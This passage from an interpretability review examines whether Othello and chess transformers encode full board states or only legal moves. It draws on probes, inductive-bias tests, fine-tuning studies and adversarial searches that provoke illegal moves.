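The same overlap, $w \cdot d$, has effects in both directions. An opposing disc on E3 makes the model more likely to predict F2 before any neuron has checked the whole line. A neuron that activates because F3 and F4 make F2 legal also makes the probe more likely to report an opposing disc on E3, whatever is on that square.

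In Wong's network, the accuracy of board probes peaked in the sixth layer and then declined, which he attributes to this interference. He later offered another explanation, that an accurate board is no longer needed once the network has computed the legal moves. Interference should make the probe misread discs in ways that fit the predicted moves, but under the second explanation the errors should not follow that pattern. Wong did not compare the two explanations. Zhang's probes show a similar decline, from 98.0 per cent in the fifth layer to 96.8 per cent in the sixth and last.

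The network may benefit from some of the overlap between directions. Nanda argues that the direction for "A4 is empty" should overlap with the output direction for A4, because a move to an occupied square is never legal. The network also seems to have enough room to represent the known features without overlap. Wong counted at most 163 directions for moves, positions and board features, in a vector of 256 numbers, but the network may use others that nobody has identified.

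The overlap means that in the last few layers, the network encodes the board and the legal moves partly along the same directions. But in the larger eight-by-eight network, the mine/yours probes lose almost no accuracy at the last layer, which would be impossible if the board directions had merged with the directions for the 60 moves.

An appendix to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tests whether the network also keeps a second copy of the board. The researchers trained probes after the sixth layer, removed the directions those probes used for each square, and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, the level of random guessing, and they concluded that there is only one copy. The second figure is oddly low, because the new probes should have beaten chance even without a second copy. The move number alone gives a fair idea of which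 squares are full, and a square must be empty if moving there is legal. The result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Legal moves before the board

Late in the game, the full set of legal moves often becomes correct in an earlier layer than the full board, which would not happen if the network always computed the full board first. Nanda and colleagues found the first such cases around move 30. These cases became more frequent towards the end of the game, as did positions where no layer had a completely correct board. In the first few moves, the board and the legal moves sometimes became correct in the same layer, perhaps because the network has memorised common openings.

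The comparison is stricter for the board than for the moves. The board must be right on all 64 squares at every stage of the game, while the moves count as correct when the top-ranked squares are exactly the legal ones, which becomes easier as the board fills up. With four empty squares and three legal moves, picking three of the empty squares at random gives the right answer a quarter of the time. If every empty square is legal, knowing which squares are empty is enough to get the moves right.

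The trend held when Nanda and colleagues checked only the squares that matter for the legal moves, and when they required only 90 per cent of the board to be right. These checks make the board test less strict, but they don't address how easy the move test has become.

The network can tell empty squares from occupied ones after the first layer's attention step, so it has the information for this shortcut early. The shortcut could even come directly from the overlap between directions. If the direction for "this square is empty" points partly towards playing there, applying the output weights to an early layer will favour empty squares, most of which are legal late in the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may combine emptiness with other simple features, such as whether a square lies on the border or has the player's own discs around it.

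Error rates suggest that knowing which squares are empty is enough to identify legal moves only at the very end of the game. Wong's network never ranked an illegal move first during the first 11 moves or on the last move, when only one square is left. Its error rate peaked at 1.4 per cent, at move 27 of 32. Cao and colleagues found that the eight-by-eight network gave illegal moves more probability late in the game, which also suggests that it can't simply treat every empty square as legal.

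The board edits by Nanda and colleagues still worked in the second half of the game, so the network has not switched to a method that ignores the discs. Most likely, early layers compute a rough estimate of the legal moves, largely from the empty squares, and later layers use the discs to correct it where it is wrong.

This supports the view that the network uses the board state as an intermediate step in finding legal moves for most of the game, although a shortcut can find the same moves first in some late positions. It does not show how well the network could do with the shortcut alone, because the edits replace one board with another and so always give the later layers disc colours to work from. Removing the colours while keeping the empty squares, then counting illegal moves at each stage of the game, would measure this directly.

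## What Othello models carry over to new tasks

A model that predicts random Othello moves loses nothing at a given moment by ignoring discs that don't affect which moves are legal, but those discs can matter on a different task. For example, a model needs the colour of square 4 to tell who is ahead on the one-row boards P (`.OOOX.`) and R (`.OOXX.`). Researchers can teach a trained model such a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing to train its existing weights on new examples. If the model learned the full board from predicting moves, it should have a head start.

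### The inductive bias probe

A small set of examples never determines the right answer for every new input, so any learning system has to extrapolate. Its *inductive bias* is its tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues test whether a model's inductive bias follows the Othello board. Their method has five steps:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1. Histories that lead to the same board get the same label.
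2. Draw 100 histories and fine-tune a copy of the model to predict their labels.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for held-out histories.
4. Repeat with new random labels, until there are 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Sample 2,000 histories, pair them up, and count how often the copies give both members of a pair the same label.

Because the labels are random, there is no right answer for a board that isn't among the 100 examples. The probe therefore measures agreement between predictions rather than accuracy. Let $\hat m_D(h)$ be the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$ predicts for history $h$. Before rescaling, the two scores are

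$$\text{R-IB} = P\big[\hat m_D(h) = \hat m_D(h') \mid \varphi(h) = \varphi(h')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(h) = \hat m_D(h') \mid \varphi(h) \neq \varphi(h')\big].$$

R-IB is high if the model makes similar predictions for histories with the same board, and D-IB is high if its predictions distinguish different boards. A learner that used the board perfectly would always make the same prediction for the same board. Its predictions for two different boards would match half the time, because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that this learner gets 1 and an uninformative model gets 0. (One sentence in their appendix reverses the scale.) They don't print the formula, but the published values fit the obvious one, in which predictions differ for $(1 - \text{R-IB})/2$ of same-board pairs and $\text{D-IB}/2$ of different-board pairs.

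To test the legal-move answer, they also compute D-IB separately for different boards that have equal legal moves and for boards whose legal moves differ. Four hypothetical learners show how to read the scores:

| Hypothetical learner | R-IB | D-IB, equal legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the full board | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses only the legal moves | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives every history the same label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
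| Tosses a coin for each history | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The coin-tosser gets a perfect D-IB, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is also high. One advantage over board probes is that the scores depend only on which histories lead to the same board, so they are the same whether the researcher describes discs as black and white or as "mine" and "yours".

### Five architectures on Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the test on a 12-layer transformer, two recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM) and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). The last four all carry a memory of fixed size from one move to the next. After training on 20 million games, each network ranked a legal move first in 99.2 to 99.9 per cent of cases. (These figures are from the paper's table. The main text gives about 90 per cent, which contradicts them.) For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned networks with random initial weights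 on the same kind of small datasets.

| Othello | Untrained R-IB | Untrained D-IB | Trained R-IB | Trained D-IB | Trained D-IB, equal legal moves | Trained D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.990 | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.681 | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.843 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
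| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.896 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

In all five trained networks, D-IB is lower for boards with the same legal moves than for boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models tend to group boards by their legal moves.

The trained transformer predicts different labels for two histories 15 per cent of the time if they lead to the same board, 23 per cent if the boards differ but have the same legal moves, and 31 per cent if the legal moves differ too. These rates would be 0, 50 and 50 per cent for a learner that used the full board, and 0, 0 and 50 per cent for one that used only the legal moves. The transformer is far from both, and its rate for different boards with the same legal moves is about halfway between its other two rates.

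The first of its three rates is evidence against both the full-state and legal-move answers. Two histories that reach the same board also have the same legal moves, so a model that relied only on the board or only on its legal moves would always treat them the same. After fine-tuning, the transformer's predictions must still depend on something else in the history, such as the order of the moves.

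### Other explanations for the gap

Pairs of boards with the same legal moves are too rare to explain the low overall D-IB. The overall score is an average over pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones, and the transformer's 0.624 is almost the same as its 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves can therefore make up only about 1 per cent of the total, and distinguishing all of them perfectly would have raised the transformer's D-IB only to about 0.63. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from pairs that a legal-move representation would distinguish.

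Some of the shortfall may come from the small number of examples. Many boards in the sample probably have no label in a given dataset. Even a model that represents the board perfectly might give all of them the same default answer, which would lower its D-IB. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853. But its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578, so more examples did not bring the model closer to using the board. It may have been memorising individual move lists. Fine-tuning the transformer for 500 steps instead of 50 changed each score by only about 0.01.

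The choice of histories also affects the scores. In randomly sampled games, two histories almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. A model that tracked only which squares had been played would therefore seem to track the full board. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, plus every shorter prefix of each, for a total of 2,100 histories.

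This precaution works for the complete openings, but most pairs in the sample have different numbers of moves. A model that tracked only which squares were occupied, not the colours of the pieces, could tell those pairs apart. Its R-IB would also be perfect, because identical boards have identical occupied squares. Tracking occupied squares may partly explain why the untrained transformer does so well, with about the same R-IB as the trained one and a much higher D-IB. The untrained RNN's D-IB of 0.990 has a different explanation. Its R-IB is only 0.228, so it behaves more like the coin-tosser.

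Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike overall. A legal move needs an empty square with an opposing disc beside it, so two boards with the same legal moves share at least those empty squares and probably many of the discs around them. Any model that gives similar boards similar labels would then show the gap in D-IB, whether or not it represents legal moves. Vafa and colleagues report no control for similarity. They could have compared pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares, or computed the two D-IB scores for untrained networks.

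### The five-position walk

The walk along a line of five positions avoids some of these problems. It has only five states, so 100 examples almost always label each one many times. Every model's top choice was always legal.

| Five-position walk | Untrained R-IB | Untrained D-IB | Trained R-IB | Trained D-IB | Trained D-IB, equal legal moves | Trained D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
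| RNN | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.740 | 0.844 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.771 | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.933 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.778 | 0.920 |

Here training raises R-IB for every network, and the transformer does worst on both measures. Its predictions differ 26 per cent of the time for two histories that end at the same position, and only 31 per cent of the time for different positions with the same legal moves. For the LSTM, the figures are 11 and 44 per cent. The transformer may do worse because, unlike a recurrent network, it can recount the steps each time. In Othello, however, the trained transformer has the highest R-IB of the five networks.

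The positions in the middle of the line have the same legal moves, but they are also close together. Pairs of them are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs with different legal moves. A model that sometimes confused neighbouring positions would therefore produce the same gap even if it did not group positions by legal moves. Vafa and colleagues describe the gap as statistically significant for all models. For the transformer on the walk, the gap is 0.084 and each of the two scores has a published margin of 0.037, so this case alone is modest evidence.

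They also varied the length of the line from two to five positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, researcher Peter Chang reports that the model had a "pretty good" inductive bias towards the true position with two or three positions, but moved away from it as they added more. A legal-move bias would produce this pattern. On a line of two or three positions, each position has its own set of legal moves, so grouping by legal moves is the same as grouping by position. With four or more positions, the two groupings differ. However, a longer line is also harder to track, which alone could lower the scores.

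### Wrong boards with the right legal moves

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole Othello board. The predicted board was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They plot this result for Mamba models and take it as a sign that the models recover just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

Random errors could have the same effect. On the one-row board P, a wrong colour on square 3 or square 4 leaves the legal moves unchanged, while an error on square 2 or square 5 makes X's only move illegal. A model that got one disc wrong at random would still have the right legal moves half the time. Showing that the model's errors fall on harmless discs more often than chance would require changing as many discs as the model gets wrong, at random on real boards, and counting how often the legal moves stay the same. Vafa and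 colleagues don't report this comparison.

In the six-layer Othello network that Rofin and colleagues studied, linear probes read the discs whose colour affects the legal moves more accurately than the rest. This gap appeared at every layer and grew with depth. Probes still read the other discs better than chance, which would not be possible if the network encoded only the legal moves. The study covers one training run of a fairly small network, so it isn't clear how large the gap is in other models. In the eight-layer Othello-GPT that Cao and colleagues studied, a linear probe is right on 99.4 to 99.5 per cent of squares in the last three layers, which leaves little room for such a gap.

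### Learning to count discs

The clearest evidence that Othello models carry more than legal moves to new tasks comes from the same study as the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board after every move: whether there are more black or white discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black has more discs than White along the edge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

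| Network | More discs, untrained | More discs, trained | Top or bottom half, untrained | Top or bottom half, trained | Edge, untrained | Edge, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 | 90.1 | 86.4 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| Mamba | 81.6 | 93.7 | 88.8 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 | 97.0 | 89.1 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 |

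Pretraining on moves helped every network on every question. On the first question, it cut the transformer's error rate from 24.6 to 4.4 per cent. The networks without pretraining had the same fine-tuning, so the improvement must come from what the pretrained networks learned by predicting moves.

Legal moves alone are unlikely to account for accuracy this high, because the disc count depends on every disc, including those like the one on square 4 of P, which affects no current or later move. The number of legal moves may give a rough idea of who is ahead, but nobody seems to have measured how accurate that estimate would be. Accuracy can also be high with an imperfect board, since a few misread discs change the answer only when the count is close.

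These results are hard to reconcile with the inductive bias scores. Training on moves made the transformer much better at counting discs, but it left R-IB unchanged and lowered D-IB. Vafa and colleagues still say that models with better inductive bias scores do better on the three questions. They combine the scores into a ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report that its correlation with performance is between 0.46 and 0.97, without a plus or minus sign.

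Calculating the ratio for all ten networks in the paper's tables reproduces the reported correlations to within 0.005, but in the opposite direction from the one the paper describes. Networks with a higher ratio had lower accuracy and higher loss. The highest correlations, for the edge question, depend heavily on the untrained RNN. Its nearly random predictions give it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 4.6. (One caption defines the ratio as R-IB / D-IB, but that version would give a higher score to a model that fails to tell boards apart, and it doesn't reproduce the reported values.) The published data therefore don't support using this ratio to predict how well a model will learn a new task about the board.

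### Whether fine-tuning erases what a model knew

Fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, so a poor result might be due more to the fine-tuning than to the original model. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the inductive bias probe in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated an experiment from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of orbiting planets. The transformer did this almost perfectly, but did badly when they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

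Internò and colleagues left the original transformer unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its activations. On orbits outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the probe's accuracy came from the transformer's processing. After full fine-tuning the correlation was 0.05, and after fine-tuning only the last layer it was 0.65. The neurons that changed most during fine-tuning became less closely related to a planet's speed and distance from its star. The fine-tuning examples all used a star of the same mass, and Internò and colleagues argue that such narrow data made the model more likely to lose information it had encoded.

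Fine-tuning can also make a model appear to have encoded more beforehand than it did. Internò and colleagues tested networks on a simulation of exploding stars. All the networks predicted the next state poorly, and linear probes recovered little information about the star's internal energy. Full fine-tuning still reached a correlation of 0.71 with that energy, apparently by learning the task from scratch.

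This is a good reason not to infer from a low R-IB or D-IB that the board is missing from a model's activations. It doesn't refute the inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues designed to measure how a model learns rather than what its activations contain. The study doesn't cover Othello, where fine-tuning on disc counts evidently benefited from what the models had already learned. But those tasks had many labels that depended on the discs in a regular way, while fine-tuning on 100 random labels does much less to keep the board represented in the model. Repeating the Othello probe with the original weights frozen and only a linear readout trained on each dataset would show how much of the result comes from changes to the weights.

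### How a model can encode the board without relying on it

Even a frozen model could contain the full board and still generalise mainly by legal moves. A simplified model with two features shows how. Suppose that the activation vector for a position is

$$x = (A\,l,\; B\,b),$$

where $l$ is 1 if square 1 is a legal move, and $b$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the colour of square 4. The constants $A$ and $B$ determine how strongly the vector expresses each feature. P and R have the same $l$ but opposite values of $b$.

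Now train a linear readout $w \cdot x$, starting from $w = 0$, on a single example: P, with the label $+1$. One step of gradient descent makes $w$ proportional to $x_P$, so the scores for the two boards are proportional to

$$x_P \cdot x_P = A^2 + B^2, \qquad x_P \cdot x_R = A^2 - B^2.$$

If $A = 3$ and $B = 1$, these come to 10 and 8. The readout treats R almost like P, although the vector encodes the colour of square 4 without error. Training on many examples in which that colour determines the label would shift the weight to the second feature, and the readout $w = (0, 1)$ would separate the two boards perfectly. A board probe trained on thousands of games has enough examples for this, as does a model that learns to count discs, but a model fine-tuned on 100 random labels may not.

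Real fine-tuning changes the features as well as the readout, and no one has measured the equivalents of $A$ and $B$ in an Othello model. The widening gap that Rofin and colleagues found in deeper layers suggests that discs affecting the legal moves become more prominent there. They attribute the grouping by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues observed to the direct part of the training signal. Their evidence supports this explanation, but it comes from probes on a different network, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning test.

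Similarly, in chess models, the board information that a probe can read is largely separate from move prediction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares a board probe with the part of the model that outputs the next move, using the same vector as input to both. The direction that most affects the probe's reading is nearly perpendicular to the one that most affects the predicted move.

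## Chess models: readable boards and illegal moves

Othello and chess both have pieces in two colours, but Othello has one type of piece and chess has six, each with its own way of moving. Whether a chess move is legal also depends on more of the board, because a move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack. A bishop in one corner can therefore make a pawn move near the opposite corner illegal.

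### The right to castle

The rules of chess also refer to facts that no square shows. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook jumps to its other side. White can castle kingside only if the king on e1 and the rook on h1 have never moved. Consider two games, with each move written as a start square and a destination:

- e2e4, e7e5
- e2e4, e7e5, e1e2, e8e7, e2e1, e7e8

In the second game, both kings move forward and back again. Both games end with the same pieces on the same squares and White to move. White also has the same legal moves in both, because a bishop and a knight still stand between the king and the rook. But after g1f3, b8c6, f1c4, f8c5, White can castle in the first game and not in the second. Like P and Q on the one-row Othello board, the two positions have the same legal-move set but different minimal states. The shortest continuation that distinguishes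 them is five moves long.

Castling rights are therefore a good test of whether a chess model encodes more than the legal moves. An ordinary board probe isn't enough for this test, because the contents of all 64 squares are the same in both games. A researcher would need to probe for the castling right itself, in positions where castling is still blocked. The probe would also need a baseline, because White keeps the kingside right exactly as long as neither e1 nor h1 appears in the move list, and even an untrained network might preserve that information.

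En passant is less useful for this purpose. When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn beside it may capture it as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. If no enemy pawn can make the capture, the chance expires without affecting which moves are legal, so a model can predict legal moves without tracking it.

### Asking a model where the pieces are

Toshniwal and colleagues tested piece tracking without a probe. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games and, in a random 15 per cent of moves, inserted a letter for the type of piece that moved. At test time they gave the model an ordinary move list followed by a letter, such as N for knight. The model's next token was its prediction of a square occupied by a knight.

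The researchers used 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game. Given a letter for a piece type, the model named a correct square every time when that type moved next in the real game, and 99.6 per cent of the time for other types. In a second test, they gave a version trained without letters a piece's starting square and asked for a destination. The answer was legal 97.7 per cent of the time for the piece that moved next and 91.9 per cent for other pieces.

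These tests cover only pieces that can move. If one rook can move and the other is boxed in, naming the boxed-in rook counts as an error. A model could get a perfect score without encoding the position of any piece that has no legal move, so the results don't show whether it encodes the full state or only the legal moves.

The model relied on the early part of the game. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, accuracy on the destination test fell from 97.7 to 95.8 per cent. An LSTM, which has to store the whole game in a fixed-size memory, reached 93.4 per cent. The amount of training data mattered more. With only 15,000 training games, the transformer's accuracy was 74.0 per cent, and adding the piece letters during training raised it to 88.4 per cent.

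### Karvonen's probes and edits

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied the network's internals. He trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The smaller model made a legal move 99.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 99.8 per cent. The larger model scored 64 per cent against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

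Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.1 per cent of squares in the smaller model and 99.6 per cent in the larger one, compared with about 75 per cent in untrained networks. Following the Othello results, Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, so that each could label pieces as "mine" or "yours". The probes were most accurate at the sixth of the smaller model's 8 layers and the twelfth of the larger model's 16.

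To test whether the models use this board, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on the board without that piece. The table gives the percentage of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Model | Legal with the piece removed | Legal on the original board |
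|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0 | 99.8 |
| 8 layers, with edit | 90.4 | 81.8 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5 | 99.9 |
| 16 layers, with edit | 92.0 | 85.4 |

Much of the improvement could have come from merely discouraging the model from moving the removed piece, because most moves that are legal after a piece disappears were legal before. However, the last column shows that at least 6.6 per cent of the 16-layer model's moves were legal only because the piece was gone, for example when a queen moved onto the square the piece had occupied. Discouraging moves by one piece wouldn't make its square available to the others, so the edit did more than that. But it also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

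Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the smaller model. These are the percentages of moves that were legal with the piece removed:

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

The edit works best in the middle of the network. At the last layer, it barely changes the 41.0 per cent the model reaches without any edit. The model seems to use the board in its middle layers but no longer use it by the end, as the stepping-stone answer predicts.

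None of these probes covers castling rights. Karvonen writes in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* that his model learned castling and en passant, among other rules. But a model needs the information for legal castling only when castling becomes possible, and it can then use attention to find any earlier king move. No published test seems to be restricted to positions where a player has the right to castle but can't yet use it.

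### An estimate of the players' skill

Karvonen's models also encode the players' skill, which is not part of the game state. Karvonen trained linear probes to distinguish players with an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probes were right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger model and 69.3 per cent on an untrained copy. Their accuracy peaked at the last layer, while the board probes peaked earlier.

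He then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and added the difference between the averages to the model. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger model's score against Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting the difference reduced it to 11.9 per cent. Adding it helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. The skill probe had classified 99.4 per cent of such games as played by weak players, so the unedited model was probably predicting weak moves to match.

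A player's rating has no effect on which moves are legal, but it helps to predict which one a person will choose.

### Searching for illegal moves

A model that usually makes legal moves in ordinary games can still make illegal moves often in others. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods, and then played against them to provoke illegal moves. The models are 12-layer transformers that use the same notation as Toshniwal and colleagues. Three of the datasets contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish and 16 million human games from Lichess, respectively.

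One of the four training methods is ordinary next-token prediction. Another trains the model on all the legal moves. For the first token of a move, the target gives equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and for the second, to every square that the chosen piece can reach. The loss is otherwise unchanged. The rules, rather than the players' choices, determine the target probabilities, so estimating the players' skill doesn't help a model trained this way on Lichess games. The other two methods combine each of these with a linear board probe, which is attached to the last layer and trained together with the model.

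In each test game, the attacker plays White and makes only legal moves, and the model replies with its top choice as Black. The strongest attack considers every legal move $a$ and plays the one that gives the highest probability to some illegal reply $b$:

$$\max_{a \text{ legal}} \;\; \max_{b \text{ illegal after } ha} \; p(b \mid ha).$$

Another attack plays the move that makes the board probe's reading least accurate. A third, which Vafa and colleagues introduced, plays the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability. For comparison, Balogh and Jelasity also had White play at random or play the legal moves to which the model gave the highest probability. Each attack started from 1,000 openings in the model's training data. The table gives the percentage of games in which models trained on random games made an illegal move.

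| White's moves | 500,000 games, next token | 2 million games, next token | 10 million games, next token | 10 million games, all legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for illegal replies | 99.6 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 99.2 |
| Mislead the board probe | 88.6 | 77.9 | 54.1 | 81.1 |
| Least likely legal move | 94.6 | 84.1 | 51.6 | 90.2 |
| Random | 95.4 | 85.4 | 67.3 | 87.4 |
| Model's favourite legal move | 41.9 | 40.8 | 17.2 | 90.0 |

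On ordinary test games, all the models trained on the largest datasets choose a legal move between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time. But the strongest attack succeeds in 97.2 per cent of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. In 44.5 per cent of games the model played an illegal move, and in 50.2 per cent it predicted that the game was over when it wasn't. (These add up to 94.7 per cent, slightly less than the total.) A false ending also breaks the rules, because no random game in the training data ends by resignation or agreement.

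The model's low error rate in ordinary play is easier to reconcile with its near-certain failure under attack than it seems. The model errs on 0.14 per cent of ordinary moves. If these errors were independent, it would make at least one in about 13 per cent of games of average length (97 moves). The attack also examines many positions before choosing a move. It lasted 51.5 moves on average, or about 26 turns for White. With 25 legal moves per turn, White would examine about 650 positions, and randomly scattered errors would appear in at least one of them in about 60 per cent of games.

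The attack does better than this rough estimate, so it probably also steers games towards positions where the model is weak. In another test, the attack still succeeded in 95.8 per cent of games when the model picked at random among its four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign of whole regions of weak knowledge, not just isolated mistakes. They repeated the experiments with 24 models based on the newer LLaMA design and found them even easier to attack.

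### Training on all the legal moves

Training on all the legal moves seems to make models worse when measured by the share of failed games, but it improves how long they last. On 10 million random games, it raised the average game length from 51.5 to 81.4 moves against the strongest attack, and from 106.5 to 131.3 against random play.

The conflict comes at least partly from a length limit. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many of the models suddenly start to fail when a game passes that length. A model trained on all the legal moves does not favour good ones, so it rarely finishes a game quickly and often reaches the limit. Against random play, illegal moves account for only 6.2 percentage points of its 87.4 per cent failure rate, and false endings for 5.6. Most of the remaining failures probably happen past the limit.

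Balogh and Jelasity infer from this breakdown that the models lack an abstract board representation independent of game length. A simpler possible cause is that the GPT-2 design they used learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the longest training game. A model could represent the board well and still fail when it receives an untrained vector. The LLaMA models encode position differently, and some keep producing legal moves past the limit, although they also depend heavily on length.

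With finite training data, a model trained on all the legal moves can still play illegal ones. Under the strongest attack, the model trained this way on 10 million random games played an illegal move in 50.7 per cent of games, compared with 44.5 per cent for its next-token counterpart. So even training directly on the set of legal moves didn't give the model a reliable representation of that set.

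### Unfamiliar openings

The next-token model trained on Lichess games seems far more reliable. From familiar openings, the strongest attack succeeded in only about 39 per cent of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model avoids illegal moves by playing sensible ones, which lead to positions like those in its training data. So they started games with random legal moves that were not in that data.

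| White's moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for illegal replies | about 39 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Mislead the board probe | about 6 | 8.0 | 14.8 | 24.5 |
| Least likely legal move | about 7 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 37.4 |
| Random | 10.7 | 24.4 | 36.0 | 49.5 |
| Model's favourite legal move | 28.7 | 20.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 |

Almost every attack works better when the opening is more unusual. The Othello network trained on championship games behaved similarly when random moves interrupted its play. Longer openings also bring a game closer to the 150-move limit, which may explain part of the increase between 20-move and 60-move openings. The limit is less likely to explain the rise from 39 to 67 per cent at the shortest length.

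Models trained on random play or on all the legal moves make most of their mistakes with the king, while next-token models trained on the large expert-play datasets make most of theirs with pawns. King moves are hard to check because their legality depends on every square the opponent attacks. Experts choose only a few of the legal king moves, so predicting their games depends less on working out the rest.

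### Do the moves depend on the readable board?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board a probe reads has no causal role in predicting moves. They offer four pieces of evidence. Misleading the probe is a poor way to provoke illegal moves, often worse than playing at random. Training a board probe along with the model makes the board almost perfectly readable but hardly changes how often attacks succeed. The directions that affect the probe's output are nearly perpendicular to those that affect the move prediction. And most of the illegal moves the model plays are also illegal on the board the probe reads.

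All of this evidence comes from the last layer. After that layer, only a linear map separates the vector from the predicted tokens, so the model can no longer compute legal moves from a board. If the model uses the board in its middle layers, a copy still present in the last layer may have no further effect. Karvonen's single-layer edits show this pattern, with a strong effect at the fifth layer and almost none at the eighth. His model is smaller and reads games character by character, so the comparison is not exact.

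The probes that Balogh and Jelasity attacked are also less accurate than his. On the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the probe reads 95.5 per cent of all squares correctly, but only 88.1 per cent when correctly read empty squares are excluded. The probe labels pieces as white or black, which made a linear representation hard to read in Othello. An attack that maximises such a probe's errors may exploit weaknesses in the probe instead of the model.

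The joint training result is harder to dismiss. Joint training raised the accuracy of the last-layer probe on this dataset to almost 100 per cent, yet the strongest attack still succeeded in 97.6 per cent of games, compared with 97.2 per cent without joint training. An almost perfectly readable board is evidently not enough for legal play. But the extra training rewards the model only for making the board readable at the last layer, which it can do without changing how it computes its moves.

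Balogh and Jelasity computed the gradients of the probe's loss and the prediction loss with respect to the final vector. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was between 0 and 0.034 for all 24 models. The vectors have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, positive or negative. Nearly perpendicular gradients are therefore the default, even when an earlier layer used one feature to help compute the other. An average can also hide larger positive and negative values that cancel out.

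The prediction gradient also says little about legality. If $w_b$ is the output direction for token $b$ and the next token is $a$, the gradient is

$$\sum_b p(b \mid h)\,w_b - w_a.$$

A good model gives illegal tokens almost no probability, so they contribute little to the sum, which is mostly the difference between the chosen move and the other legal moves. This gradient would push the model towards one legal move over another, and there is no reason for that direction to match an error in the board.

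The last piece of evidence concerns games in which White tried to mislead the probe. If a model applied the rules perfectly to the board that the probe reads, every illegal move it made would be legal on that board. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, this was true of only 14.4 per cent of illegal moves. With joint training the share was 5.1 per cent. (The caption of the table defines the figures this way, while a sentence in the paper's text reverses the definition.)

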